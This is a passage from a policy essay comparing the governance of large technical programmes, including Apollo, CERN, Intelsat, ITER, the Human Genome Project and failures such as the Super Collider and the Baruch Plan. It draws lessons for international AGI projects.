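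A central tool was configuration control. Engineers record an approved design and must then submit any change to a board, stating what else it would affect, what it would cost and how long it would take. If the board accepts the change, everyone works from the new drawings. Without such a rule, a team can improve its own component in a way that breaks another team's. NASA's *ASK Bookshelf* (2013) credits Phillips with spreading the practice throughout Apollo, while Mueller made the field centres accept stronger project management. Von Braun reportedly complained, "We can lick gravity, but sometimes the paperwork is overwhelming," a line NASA still quotes.

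The office also had to be able to judge its contractors' work. Von Braun's engineers once took apart every rocket stage that the manufacturer North American delivered, which almost stopped production. When Webb told them to trust American industry, an engineer showed him a rag they had found inside a stage. The two sides compromised by reserving 10 per cent of NASA's funding for in-house expertise and checking contractors.

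### Testing everything together

Mueller's boldest decision was to test the complete Saturn V rocket and spacecraft together from the first flight, which NASA called all-up testing. Von Braun's team had planned to add one working part of the new rocket at a time, with water in place of the upper stages on the first flights. Mueller told the centres to make the change in October 1963, in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*.

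Stage-by-stage testing makes a failure easier to trace, but it takes years and uses more rockets. Planners had expected at least ten uncrewed Saturn V flights, but with Mueller's all-up testing there were two. The first, in November 1967, went very well. On the second, in April 1968, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart, but engineers found the causes and NASA put a crew on the third flight. Von Braun later accepted, in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, that a landing in 1969 would have been impossible without all-up testing.

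The gamble was reasonable partly because no astronauts were on board, so a failed test would have meant losing a rocket and some time. NASA was less careful with tests on the ground.

### After the fire

On 27 January 1967, a fire broke out in an Apollo spacecraft during a launch-pad rehearsal and killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. Investigators thought an exposed wire had probably started it. The cabin held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time.

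Before the Apollo 1 fire, NASA already had a programme office and change boards, and people within the programme had warned of problems. A support contractor had warned the spacecraft's manager about fire. Phillips had written a report in 1965 severely criticising North American's work, but managers softened the criticism at each level, and Lambright found that Webb had not known of the report. A Senate committee blamed years of success with pure oxygen for "overconfidence and complacency", in a passage that NASA has published.

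After the fire, Webb replaced several managers, made North American replace its own, and hired Boeing to supervise how the parts fitted together. George Low, the new spacecraft manager in Houston, set up a board for design changes that *Chariots for Apollo* describes as exceedingly tough. Engineers gave the spacecraft a new hatch and fireproof materials, and changed the cabin's atmosphere. Apollo first flew a crew in October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire.

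President Johnson let NASA investigate itself first, and Congress waited for the results. That trust gave the agency time to recover, although its report was harsh enough to satisfy most critics. Webb used up much of his credibility defending the programme and left shortly before the first crewed flight. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, and the last crew left it in December 1972. By then NASA's budget had fallen far below its peak, since the agency had done what Kennedy asked and the coalition behind it had never agreed on what should come next.

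The table compares the two programmes at the moment they began, taking 1942 for the Manhattan Project and 1961 for Apollo.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| State of the science | Fission known, but no chain reaction and only traces of plutonium | Principles known, with hard engineering to do |
| Clarity of goal | A usable bomb as soon as possible | A crewed landing and safe return by the end of 1969 |
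| Authority | An Army officer with top wartime priority | A civilian agency with the president's backing, but no strong programme office yet |
| Funding | Secret and almost unlimited | Public, with a vote in Congress every year |
| Rivals | Germany, which was much less advanced than feared | The Soviet Union, visibly ahead |
| Coordination in place | Army, scientists and industry; informal exchange with Britain; nothing with Germany | NASA, the military and industry; nothing with the Soviet Union on reaching the Moon |

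## How have countries run technical programmes together?

The United States directed Apollo alone and kept control of the Manhattan Project even after British and Canadian scientists joined it. When several governments share a programme, they have to agree on who pays, who decides and who gets the contracts, and no higher authority can impose an answer. Four programmes since the Second World War have handled this very differently. CERN runs the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Intelsat built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France. The Human Genome Project worked out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA.

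### CERN: one country, one vote

Physicists in post-war Europe wanted particle accelerators to match the American ones, but most European countries could not afford to build one alone. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, to pass a resolution supporting regional laboratories. The resolution did not commit anyone to pay for one. In February 1952, after more than a year of planning by physicists and officials, 11 countries signed a temporary agreement that set up a council to design a shared laboratory.

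That council chose Geneva as the site in October 1952. Its designers visited Brookhaven, an American laboratory, where they learned of a new way to focus particle beams. They dropped their plan for a machine of about 10 billion electronvolts and designed one of 25 billion, hoping to get the extra energy for roughly the same money.

Twelve countries then signed a permanent treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force on 29 September 1954. Digging at the site had begun four months earlier. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957 and its large one in November 1959, nine and a half years after Rabi's resolution.

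Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and may send two delegates. By custom, one represents the government and the other the country's scientists, so people who understand the physics take part in decisions about money. A simple majority decides most questions. Two-thirds of all members must agree to appoint a director-general, and all must agree to admit a new country.

Every three years the council sets a new scale of contributions, based on each country's average national income over the latest three years with figures. Rich countries therefore pay much more without getting more votes. In 2022 Germany, Britain and France paid 48 per cent of the budget and had three votes out of 23. The other 20 countries could in theory have outvoted them on anything that did not need unanimity, but the council tries to get close to unanimity because the biggest contributors would soon leave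 a project they were unhappy with.

The convention also makes it hard to stop paying. A country loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, and two-thirds of the members can expel a country that fails to meet its obligations. Founders could not give notice of leaving for the first seven years, until September 1961, almost two years after the large accelerator started. Disputes between members that the council cannot settle go to the International Court of Justice unless the members agree on another method.

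CERN's narrow purpose made its membership terms easier to accept. It does no military work, publishes its results and cannot require members to disclose information if doing so would harm their security. Members have still disagreed about how much to spend. Britain refused in 1968 to join the next big accelerator project and changed its mind two years later, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. Since 1971, CERN's convention has let a country take part in some programmes without paying for all of them.

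### Intelsat: sign quickly and renegotiate

President Kennedy called for a worldwide satellite system in May 1961, in the speech that set the goal of a Moon landing. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American government wanted a quick success in space and more influence in developing countries. It also worried that AT&T, which dominated American telephone services, would build a network mainly for the rich world. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a system with other countries.

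The United States kept the negotiations small. It avoided the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes. It negotiated with western Europe instead, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but knew they lacked the technology. They accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate later.

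Intelsat's members signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress created Comsat. By then Comsat had already ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, which went up in April 1965.

Intelsat weighted each country's vote by its share of the investment, which depended on how much it was expected to use the system. Comsat and its partners estimated this use from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States a share of about 60 per cent. Under the agreements, the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, however many countries joined, so no decision could pass without American support.

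The other members had some protection too. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. If the members were still deadlocked on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 per cent, and the United States could go ahead with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia alone. Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous anyway, perhaps because the members could predict how a vote would end.

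Comsat managed the system and bought satellites by competitive tender. Companies in member countries received contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were good enough. All members could use the technical information, and a 1965 arbitration agreement covered legal disputes.

Negotiations on permanent terms for Intelsat opened in February 1969, and the terms took effect in February 1973. The process took twice as long as the interim agreements had, and there were now far more countries to satisfy. The new terms capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from Comsat by 1979.

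By then the United States had already made the choice it cared about most, which was to put the satellites in geostationary orbit. Satellites there stay above the same point on the Earth and work with simple ground stations that poorer countries could afford. AT&T had preferred lower orbits. An interim agreement suited both sides because the United States controlled the early technical decisions, while its partners expected the American lead to shrink and their own bargaining position to improve.

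Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. It later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### ITER: every member supplies parts

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, could produce useful energy on Earth. Its reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold extremely hot gas away from the walls. The goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

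Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan at their first summit, in November 1985. Soviet, American, European and Japanese teams began a shared design in 1988. The United States left in 1999, when Congress would no longer pay. The others redesigned the machine to cost about half as much and finished the detailed engineering in 2001. The Americans returned in 2003, and China, South Korea and India joined between 2003 and 2005.

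France and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and they argued over the site until June 2005. Japan accepted the French site in return for the right to nominate the first director-general, a larger share of jobs and contracts, and European money for fusion research in Japan. The seven members (the EU counts as one, through its nuclear body Euratom) signed a treaty in November 2006, 21 years after the summit. CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*, a news report from the European Commission's research service, gave an estimated construction cost of €5 billion over ten years and 2016 as the year ITER was expected to be operating.

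The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires unanimity on the total budget, the division of costs and the choice of director-general. On most other questions, ITER's members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they vote with weights that reflect their contributions. Decisions on safety and licensing also need Europe's agreement, because Europe is the host. The members settle disputes by consultation or mediation, and use arbitration only if they agree to.

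Europe covers 45.6 per cent of ITER's construction costs and the other six members cover 9.1 per cent each. Nuclear Engineering International notes that they contribute little of this in cash and mostly contribute in kind, by supplying components, systems or buildings. The members divide the design into packages and give each a fixed credit. An agency in each country orders its packages, usually from that country's own companies, and ships them to France for assembly. If a magnet earns a credit of 100 but costs 150 to make, the country supplying it pays the extra 50.

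This arrangement attracts governments because they spend the money at home and their companies learn to build reactor parts. It also gives each country a reason to control its own costs. But ITER's director-general is responsible for the machine while others hold the main contracts. If a part is late or badly made, he cannot simply move the order to a better supplier, as Groves or NASA's managers could.

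Delays also add up. If each of the seven members had an 80 per cent chance of delivering its parts on time, independently of the others, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 21 per cent (0.8 to the power of 7). Parts also have to fit together. For example, South Korea and Europe shared the manufacture of the nine sections of the reactor chamber, which ITER has to weld into one ring.

ITER's planned dates have moved at least three times since the treaty:

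| Plan | First operation | Start of work with the full fusion fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected in 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2010 plan | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 plan | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2035 |
| 2024 plan, still in use | 2034, with a more complete machine | 2039 |

The full fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The change from 2025 to 2034 overstates the delay, because the 2025 date was for a short test with little scientific value. The start of full-fuel work is a better measure, and it moved back four years between those two plans. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the delay to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, quality problems that required repairs, and optimistic planning. The French nuclear regulator also briefly halted assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion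 reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

ITER's costs have grown even faster. The latest delay added about €5 billion, as much as the entire 2006 estimate. In 2010 the EU approved about €6.6 billion for its part of construction, and Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* describes a later estimate of €12 billion, both in 2008 prices. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) gives the latest figure for Europe's contribution, €25.8 billion. Inflation and a longer project may explain some of that increase. A reliable total for all seven members is hard to produce because each pays its own suppliers at its own prices.

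The European Court of Auditors now doubts that the EU can keep financing its share of ITER, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. Members must unanimously approve any increase in the agreed total cost, so any one of them can block it.

The shared structure probably caused some of these problems, but it is hard to say how much it contributed. Germany built a smaller fusion machine, Wendelstein 7-X, largely under its own control, and it was also about nine years late and cost roughly twice its budget. ITER has also improved without a new treaty. It reorganised its staff, and by November 2025 it was somewhat ahead of the 2024 plan and spending less than expected, according to ITER (2025). Workers installed the sixth of the nine chamber sections almost six months early, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July. The seventh followed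 in late November, and in the Xinhua article *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, Luo (2026) expects the last two by mid-2027. The schedule had just been made much easier, so this progress is only modest evidence that better management can help even under an awkward treaty.

### The Human Genome Project: no treaty at all

Biologists began seriously discussing sequencing all human DNA in 1985. The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, formally started the Human Genome Project in October 1990, planning to spend about $3 billion over 15 years. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and later China took part with their own money. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid for much of the British work.

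The funders shared goals but had no joint budget or voting council. Each decided which laboratories to support and could stop at any time. The heads of the largest centres spoke regularly by telephone, and scientists settled most disagreements on these calls or at international meetings.

Sequencing the human genome was unusually easy to divide. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which cells store in separate packages called chromosomes. Each laboratory registered the chromosome, or part of one, that it intended to sequence, so that others could work on other regions. The Sanger Centre near Cambridge produced about a third of the total. Japanese and German groups shared chromosome 21, a French centre took chromosome 14, and Chinese laboratories did about 1 per cent of the whole, on chromosome 3. If one laboratory fell behind, another could take over its region with the same kind of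 machine.

By the mid-1990s the larger risk was that laboratories would claim regions of the human genome and then keep the results to themselves or patent them. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust brought the leading scientists and funders together in Bermuda. They agreed to put any assembled sequence longer than 1,000 letters in a public database, preferably within 24 hours, and to keep the human sequence free for everyone to use.

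The Human Genome Project's Bermuda rules on data release had no legal force, but anyone could check the database to see whether a laboratory was following them. The main American and British funders also made data release a condition of their grants, so a laboratory that refused could lose its funding. Germany had planned to let companies see its data first but dropped the plan under pressure from its partners. The project therefore had all three parts of coordination capacity, although no government had signed a formal agreement.

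In 1998 Celera, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter, announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years. It could download the public project's data every day while restricting access to its own. The public funders responded by spending more and moving up the date of their first draft. Celera and the public project both announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original plan. Its sequence covered about 99 per cent of the parts that contain genes, though other scientists did not finish filling in the most repetitive stretches until 2022.

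### Speed, control and stability

The table counts from the first serious proposal in each case.

| | CERN | Intelsat | ITER | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1950 | 1961 | 1985 | 1985 |
| Main agreement | 1953 | 1964, interim | 2006 | None |
| First major result | First accelerator, 1957 | First satellite, 1965 | Research operation, planned for 2034 | Draft sequence, 2000 |
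| Time from proposal | 7 years | 4 years | 49 years | 15 years |
| Who decides | One vote per country | Votes weighted by investment | Unanimity on total cost, otherwise weighted votes | Each funder decides for itself |
| How members pay | Mainly cash, by national income | Cash, by expected use | Mostly components | Each pays its own laboratories |

Intelsat was fastest, but it had an easier technical task, because Comsat could order a working satellite in 1964, whereas nobody could order a working fusion power plant. The time taken to reach an agreement is a fairer way to compare the institutions. CERN and Intelsat each took about three years to reach one, and ITER took 21.

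Urgency and leadership probably help explain the difference. The United States wanted Intelsat quickly, had technology the others needed and could have gone ahead without them. No ITER member was in that position, and none of them seemed to see a few years' delay as disastrous. The number of countries does not explain the difference, since CERN had 12 founders and ITER has seven members.

Intelsat's interim terms gave its leading country the most control, while CERN's terms gave small countries the most say. But CERN's director-general has more control over daily work than ITER's, because CERN's members contribute money that the director-general can reallocate. The genome project had almost no central control and needed little, because a delay at one laboratory did not stop the others.

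In-kind contributions slow ITER down but may also make it stable, because expelling a country that makes specialised parts would mean designing and ordering replacements. Russia still takes part despite the EU's sanctions over the war in Ukraine, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Brussels faces a dilemma over its reliance on Russian expertise and technology. CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, which was easier because Russia had never been a member.

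ITER's treaty also barred members from leaving for ten years, until October 2017. ITER was due to open in 2016, so the ban would have covered its construction, much as CERN's seven-year ban covered the building of its accelerator. ITER was still far from ready when the ban ended, but a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs, and none has left.

### Did formal agreement have to come first?

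ITER and CERN needed a formal agreement before expensive construction began, but technical work could start earlier. CERN's designers chose their main accelerator under the temporary agreement of 1952. ITER's teams completed a whole engineering design five years before the treaty, under smaller agreements that covered only design. Governments promised little money until the plan was clear, then promised much more.

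The reactor's members needed the larger promise because a share of the machine is useless without the rest. A member that makes two-ninths of the reactor chamber has spent a great deal on parts it can't use if the others leave. A laboratory that sequences one chromosome has something useful even if everyone else gives up, so the genome project's funders could start without a guarantee from one another. They agreed on the Bermuda rules more than five years into the work, when the amount of data was about to grow quickly and they knew which problems they had to solve.

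The funders relied on institutions that already existed. Government agencies and a rich charity could pay for years of work, universities could employ the scientists, and public databases could hold the results. A group of funders without these institutions would have had to build them, and might well have needed a treaty to do it.

Intelsat lies between the two. Comsat could order the first satellite alone, but a telephone link needs a ground station at each end, so other countries had to agree to build stations and share radio frequencies. The interim agreements were enough for that, but they carried a risk for both sides because nobody knew whether the permanent terms would be acceptable.

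### What the members did not have to give up

None of the four programmes depended on its members stopping competing research, as a halt on AI training would. CERN's convention instead directs the laboratory to avoid duplicating work in its members' own institutes, and Britain, France and Germany all kept national accelerators. ITER's treaty was likewise written on the expectation that domestic fusion research would continue. *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the French research minister announced a ten-year national fusion strategy during a visit to the ITER site in November 2026. The genome project could not stop Celera, and finished sooner because of the competition.

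Intelsat is the closest precedent for restricting what members can build outside a joint programme. Its interim agreements committed members to a single global system and, according to Forethought, ruled out separate regional ones. The restriction was narrow. Members could still do satellite research and lay undersea cables, and their armed forces could have their own satellites. The Soviet Union, which was outside the agreement, launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) borrows much of Intelsat's design but would have members ban all frontier training outside the joint project.

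The limit was also easy to accept in 1964, when the Europeans could not have built a competing system anyway, but it became harder to maintain as they caught up. France and Germany developed a communications satellite called Symphonie and needed an American rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only if they used it for experiments and not for commercial service in competition with Intelsat. The condition worked once, but it strengthened the French case for a European rocket that needed no American permission. Ariane first flew in 1979. By then the permanent agreements had given members a procedure for setting up separate systems, and in the 1980s Intelsat began to compete with a European one.

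## Why have well-funded programmes failed?

People cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo and CERN as models largely because all three reached their goals. But looking only at successes can't show which features mattered, because some failed programmes had the same features. The EU's Human Brain Project had ample money, urgency and a powerful manager, as the Manhattan Project did, yet a revolt by neuroscientists forced it to replace its leadership after 16 months.

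Five famous disappointments help correct the picture, although they are too few to show how often large programmes fail. One of them, the Baruch Plan, never had a budget, but it is the closest precedent for rivals agreeing to give up a dangerous technology.

| Programme | Goal | Money | Outcome | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Cancer Act, 1971 | Conquer cancer | $1.6 billion over three years | No general cure, but lasting research institutions | Basic biology |
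| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | Computers that reason | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | Working machines that the industry passed by | A way to change a technical bet |
| Superconducting Super Collider, US, 1987–93 | The most powerful particle accelerator | About $2 billion spent, of nearly $11 billion needed | An empty tunnel | Political support that could survive rising costs |
| Human Brain Project, EU, 2013–23 | A cell-by-cell model of the brain | Up to €1 billion | Shared research tools, but no such model | Agreement among scientists on the goal |
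| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control of atomic energy | None | No treaty | Terms that both rivals preferred to an arms race |

### A cure by 1976

In January 1971, President Nixon called for a concentrated effort against cancer, like those that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. According to History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021), he promised $1.6 billion over three years and a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial.

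The comparison with Apollo was misleading. Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, pointed out that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned the Moon landings, whereas cancer researchers lacked much of the basic science. In 1971 they had not yet shown that healthy cells carry genes that can cause cancer when they go wrong. Biologists in San Francisco published key evidence for this in 1976, which was also the target year for a cure.

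In 1975, American television news was already reporting that the money had produced few tangible results, according to Retro Report's *The War on Cancer*. Benowitz's *As War On Cancer Hits 25-Year Mark, Scientists See Progress, Challenges* reports that spending had reached an estimated $28 billion by the 25th anniversary of the National Cancer Act.

The money did eventually achieve a lot. The National Cancer Institute reports that the act created a programme of cancer centres, expanded a national network for clinical trials and supported basic research. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because people smoke less. AACR (2021), a cancer research association's publication, also cautions that not every advance since 1971 is directly linked to the act.

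Whether the act failed therefore depends on the goal used to judge it. Nobody could sensibly promise a cure by a fixed date without the missing biological knowledge, but researchers could start work without it. If Congress had waited for that knowledge, it would have withheld some of the money that paid for discovering it.

### A ten-year technical bet

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 after three years of planning. It wanted computers that could reason, and it chose to build them using logic programming. In logic programming, people write down facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The engineers, many of whom came from Japanese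 computer companies, designed special hardware that could draw many inferences at once.

The engineers built their machines, but ordinary computers improved faster than the plan allowed for. If special hardware starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary computer, and ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, the advantage disappears in five years, half the length of the project. According to an account on San José State University's website, the chosen path seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with the industry by 1992. AI has since moved even further from that path, towards systems that learn from data and run on chips descended from those used for video games.

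Not everyone accepts that Japan's Fifth Generation project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the whole world, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven most admired the planning, in which Japan's leading experts collected the best ideas from abroad and agreed on a direction. He wrote in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the plan was as relevant at the end of the project as at the beginning.

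These are good reasons not to judge the project by sales alone. But a basic research programme also needs a way to respond when the evidence changes, and a broad consensus can make that harder because many people have committed to the same answer. ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI within weeks, but the Fifth Generation's managers kept to one approach for a decade.

The project also encouraged competition abroad. Partly in response, the American Defense Department began its own large programme on intelligent machines, including tanks that could steer themselves.

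### The empty tunnel in Texas

The Superconducting Super Collider had a much firmer scientific basis. American physicists proposed it in 1983 as a ring about 52 miles around that would collide two beams of protons at 40 trillion electronvolts. That is nearly three times the energy of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where physicists later found the Higgs boson after decades of searching.

An early estimate for building the Superconducting Super Collider was roughly $6 billion over ten years, according to Engineering & Science (1995). By 1993 the estimate was just under $11 billion. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* reports that official estimates had left out about $1.1 billion for detectors, early operations, land and government oversight. Managers also never fully introduced a system for tracking costs and schedules, which hid substantial overruns. Roy Schwitters, who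 directed the laboratory, told the Texas television station KIII that a one-centimetre change to the opening of the beam tube added $1 billion to the cost.

Planners had counted on $2.6 billion from outside sources, but very little foreign money arrived. President Reagan had presented the collider as a way to keep the United States ahead in science, which gave other governments little reason to pay for it.

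In 1993 the Superconducting Super Collider became an easy target for a Congress under pressure to cut the deficit. According to a contemporary report by the American Institute of Physics, one new member said that voting against it was the way to show they were serious about waste. Congress cancelled it that autumn. *The great high-energy write-off* (Robinson, 2015) puts the loss at $2 billion and 10,000 person-years of work. A programme that depends on yearly votes needs very safe majorities. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each vote, its chance of surviving ten is only about 35 per cent.

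In *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, Riordan (2000) paid special attention to the end of the Cold War, which made cutting the deficit seem more urgent and changed the priorities of American science policy. He later changed his emphasis. Riordan (2016) counted at least a dozen good reasons that people had suggested for the collider's demise, then concluded that it was simply too large and expensive for one nation to pursue mainly by itself.

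Riordan's later view fits the history of the Large Hadron Collider, which also had trouble with costs but survived at CERN, whose members share the bill and cannot easily stop paying. However, CERN already had a tunnel for it, so the two projects were not equally difficult. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because the United States paid for Apollo alone, at more than twice the price even before adjusting for inflation. Riordan's earlier explanation is hard to dismiss, since Apollo had a Soviet rival throughout its most expensive years, while the Super Collider lost its rival halfway through.

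### A brain project that divided neuroscientists

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 with 112 European institutions and up to €1 billion in public money. Its leaders wanted to build a computer model of the human brain, down to individual cells, within ten years. Many neuroscientists doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. One called the idea "crazy", according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015).

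The dispute escalated when the project's three-member executive committee, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, cut research on how groups of brain cells produce thought and behaviour. In July 2014, neuroscientists threatened in an open letter to boycott the project. They objected to its narrow approach and secretive management, and some feared that it would take money from the rest of their field. More than 150 leading researchers began the protest, and over 800 people eventually signed the letter.

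The Human Brain Project appointed mediators, who agreed with much of the criticism. Science|Business' *Rethink for Human Brain Project as it enters the final phase* reports that they blamed "unrealistic expectations". On 26 February 2015 the board voted to disband the executive committee, and a 22-member governing board took over its decisions. Zachary Mainen, one of the critics, was not sure this would make any practical difference, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*.

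The project's goal changed that year from a complete simulation to shared digital tools for brain research, which continued as EBRAINS after the project ended. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, an expert panel later assessed the whole decade very positively, though EBRAINS is not a neutral source. In a more cautious article in Medical Xpress (2023), economists found that the project's online forum had helped scientists collaborate, but thought it was still an open question whether the project had met its goals.

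The mediators criticised the original plan's ambitions as well as its management, so better management alone would not have saved it. A broader board at the start might have exposed the disagreement before the EU committed to a ten-year deadline. It might equally have produced a vaguer plan that gave every group some money.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it proposed to put them under international control in June 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb the previous August. The 12 members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission negotiated over the proposal.

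The American proposal grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had drafted that spring. They thought inspectors alone could not control national atomic programmes, because most of the steps towards fuel for a power station are also steps towards a bomb. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. If a country had such a plant of its own, that would be proof of a violation, whatever the plant's purpose. The consultants estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat.

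Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, thought a year's warning was too little protection. He added swift punishment for violators and proposed that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and set up a system of control afterwards.

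Baruch wanted inspectors to have unhindered access to every member country, and the commission's majority later drafted detailed rules for searching for hidden plants. The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared sites but largely ignored the problem of hidden ones. Its position reflected concerns about security as well as sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have endangered the Soviet Union because they could show an attacker where to strike.

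The quarrel over sanctions took up much of the negotiators' energy, though it probably mattered least. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever happened in the Security Council. The columnist Walter Lippmann and Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made this point in 1946. Gromyko nevertheless treated the veto as essential, and Baruch had praised the proposal to remove it so loudly in public that he could hardly back down.

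The order of steps was a more serious problem. Under the American plan, the authority would first survey uranium supplies, including those of the Soviet Union, and the United States would give up its bombs later, with no fixed date. If the deal had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have known where the Soviet uranium was and would still have had their bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs first, so a collapse after that step would have left it without them, facing a much larger Soviet army in Europe.

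Matching concessions might have reduced the risk, but the Soviet Union had little to concede. Wallace observed that its only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The American plan required it to give up both at the start.

On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the American plan. The *New York Herald Tribune* called it a historic agreement on major principles, in a story that Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reprints. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks dragged on until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

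Historians disagree about how much the Americans could have done differently. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, criticises them for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. She thinks Baruch's certainty about the veto may have lost them a chance to bargain. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think better policymaking would probably have made no difference without some much larger change, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or two rivals of equal strength.

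Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko put more weight on the bomb itself. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their account, Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that it would be political suicide, especially after the public learned of Soviet atomic spies. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb in any case.

Soviet documents support that view of Stalin, though they also show some movement in the Soviet position. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, although Gosling writes that neither side budged. The approval may have been only for show, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building the bomb.

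Earlier talks on controlling the bomb would at least have avoided the dispute over who disarmed first, because no country yet had one to give up. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin such talks while the three countries were still allies. Roosevelt did not act on the advice and came to suspect Bohr of being a security risk. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have agreed to controls at that point.

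### Where single causes break down

The science was the main cause of failure only in the cancer programme, which missed its deadline, and only the Baruch Plan failed because rivals could not agree. The other cases are harder to classify. The Fifth Generation's technical bet became a management failure when nobody changed it. Poor management pushed up the Super Collider's costs, but the failure was also political because Congress withdrew its support. In the Human Brain Project, a scientific dispute turned into a crisis because three people had the power to settle it by cutting their critics' field.

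For almost every explanation of these failures, there is a programme that had the same weakness and survived. The Manhattan Project went far over budget and began with much of its science unproven. Groves had at least as much power over it as Markram's committee had over the Human Brain Project. Apollo had no foreign partners to share its cost, and ITER has kept its members through decades of delay. These weaknesses seem to do the most harm in combination. The Manhattan Project could proceed despite uncertain science because it had several routes to a bomb and almost unlimited money, whereas the Fifth Generation project had one route and a fixed plan.

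Some programmes were also better able to fix their own problems. Cancer researchers could study the missing biology, and the Human Brain Project could replace its leaders and choose a more modest goal, so both produced something useful after missing their original targets. Physicists could not make Congress keep paying, and Baruch could not make Stalin feel safe without a bomb. A programme can often create the conditions it controls as it goes along, but it has to secure those that depend on other people before it commits to a plan that needs them.

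Even then, the conditions have to last. The Super Collider had political support when Reagan approved it in 1987, so anyone checking at the start would have found nothing wrong. Six years later, the Soviet Union no longer existed, the price had nearly doubled, and many of the people voting on the project had never committed to supporting it.

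## Does the record of past programmes apply to alignment?

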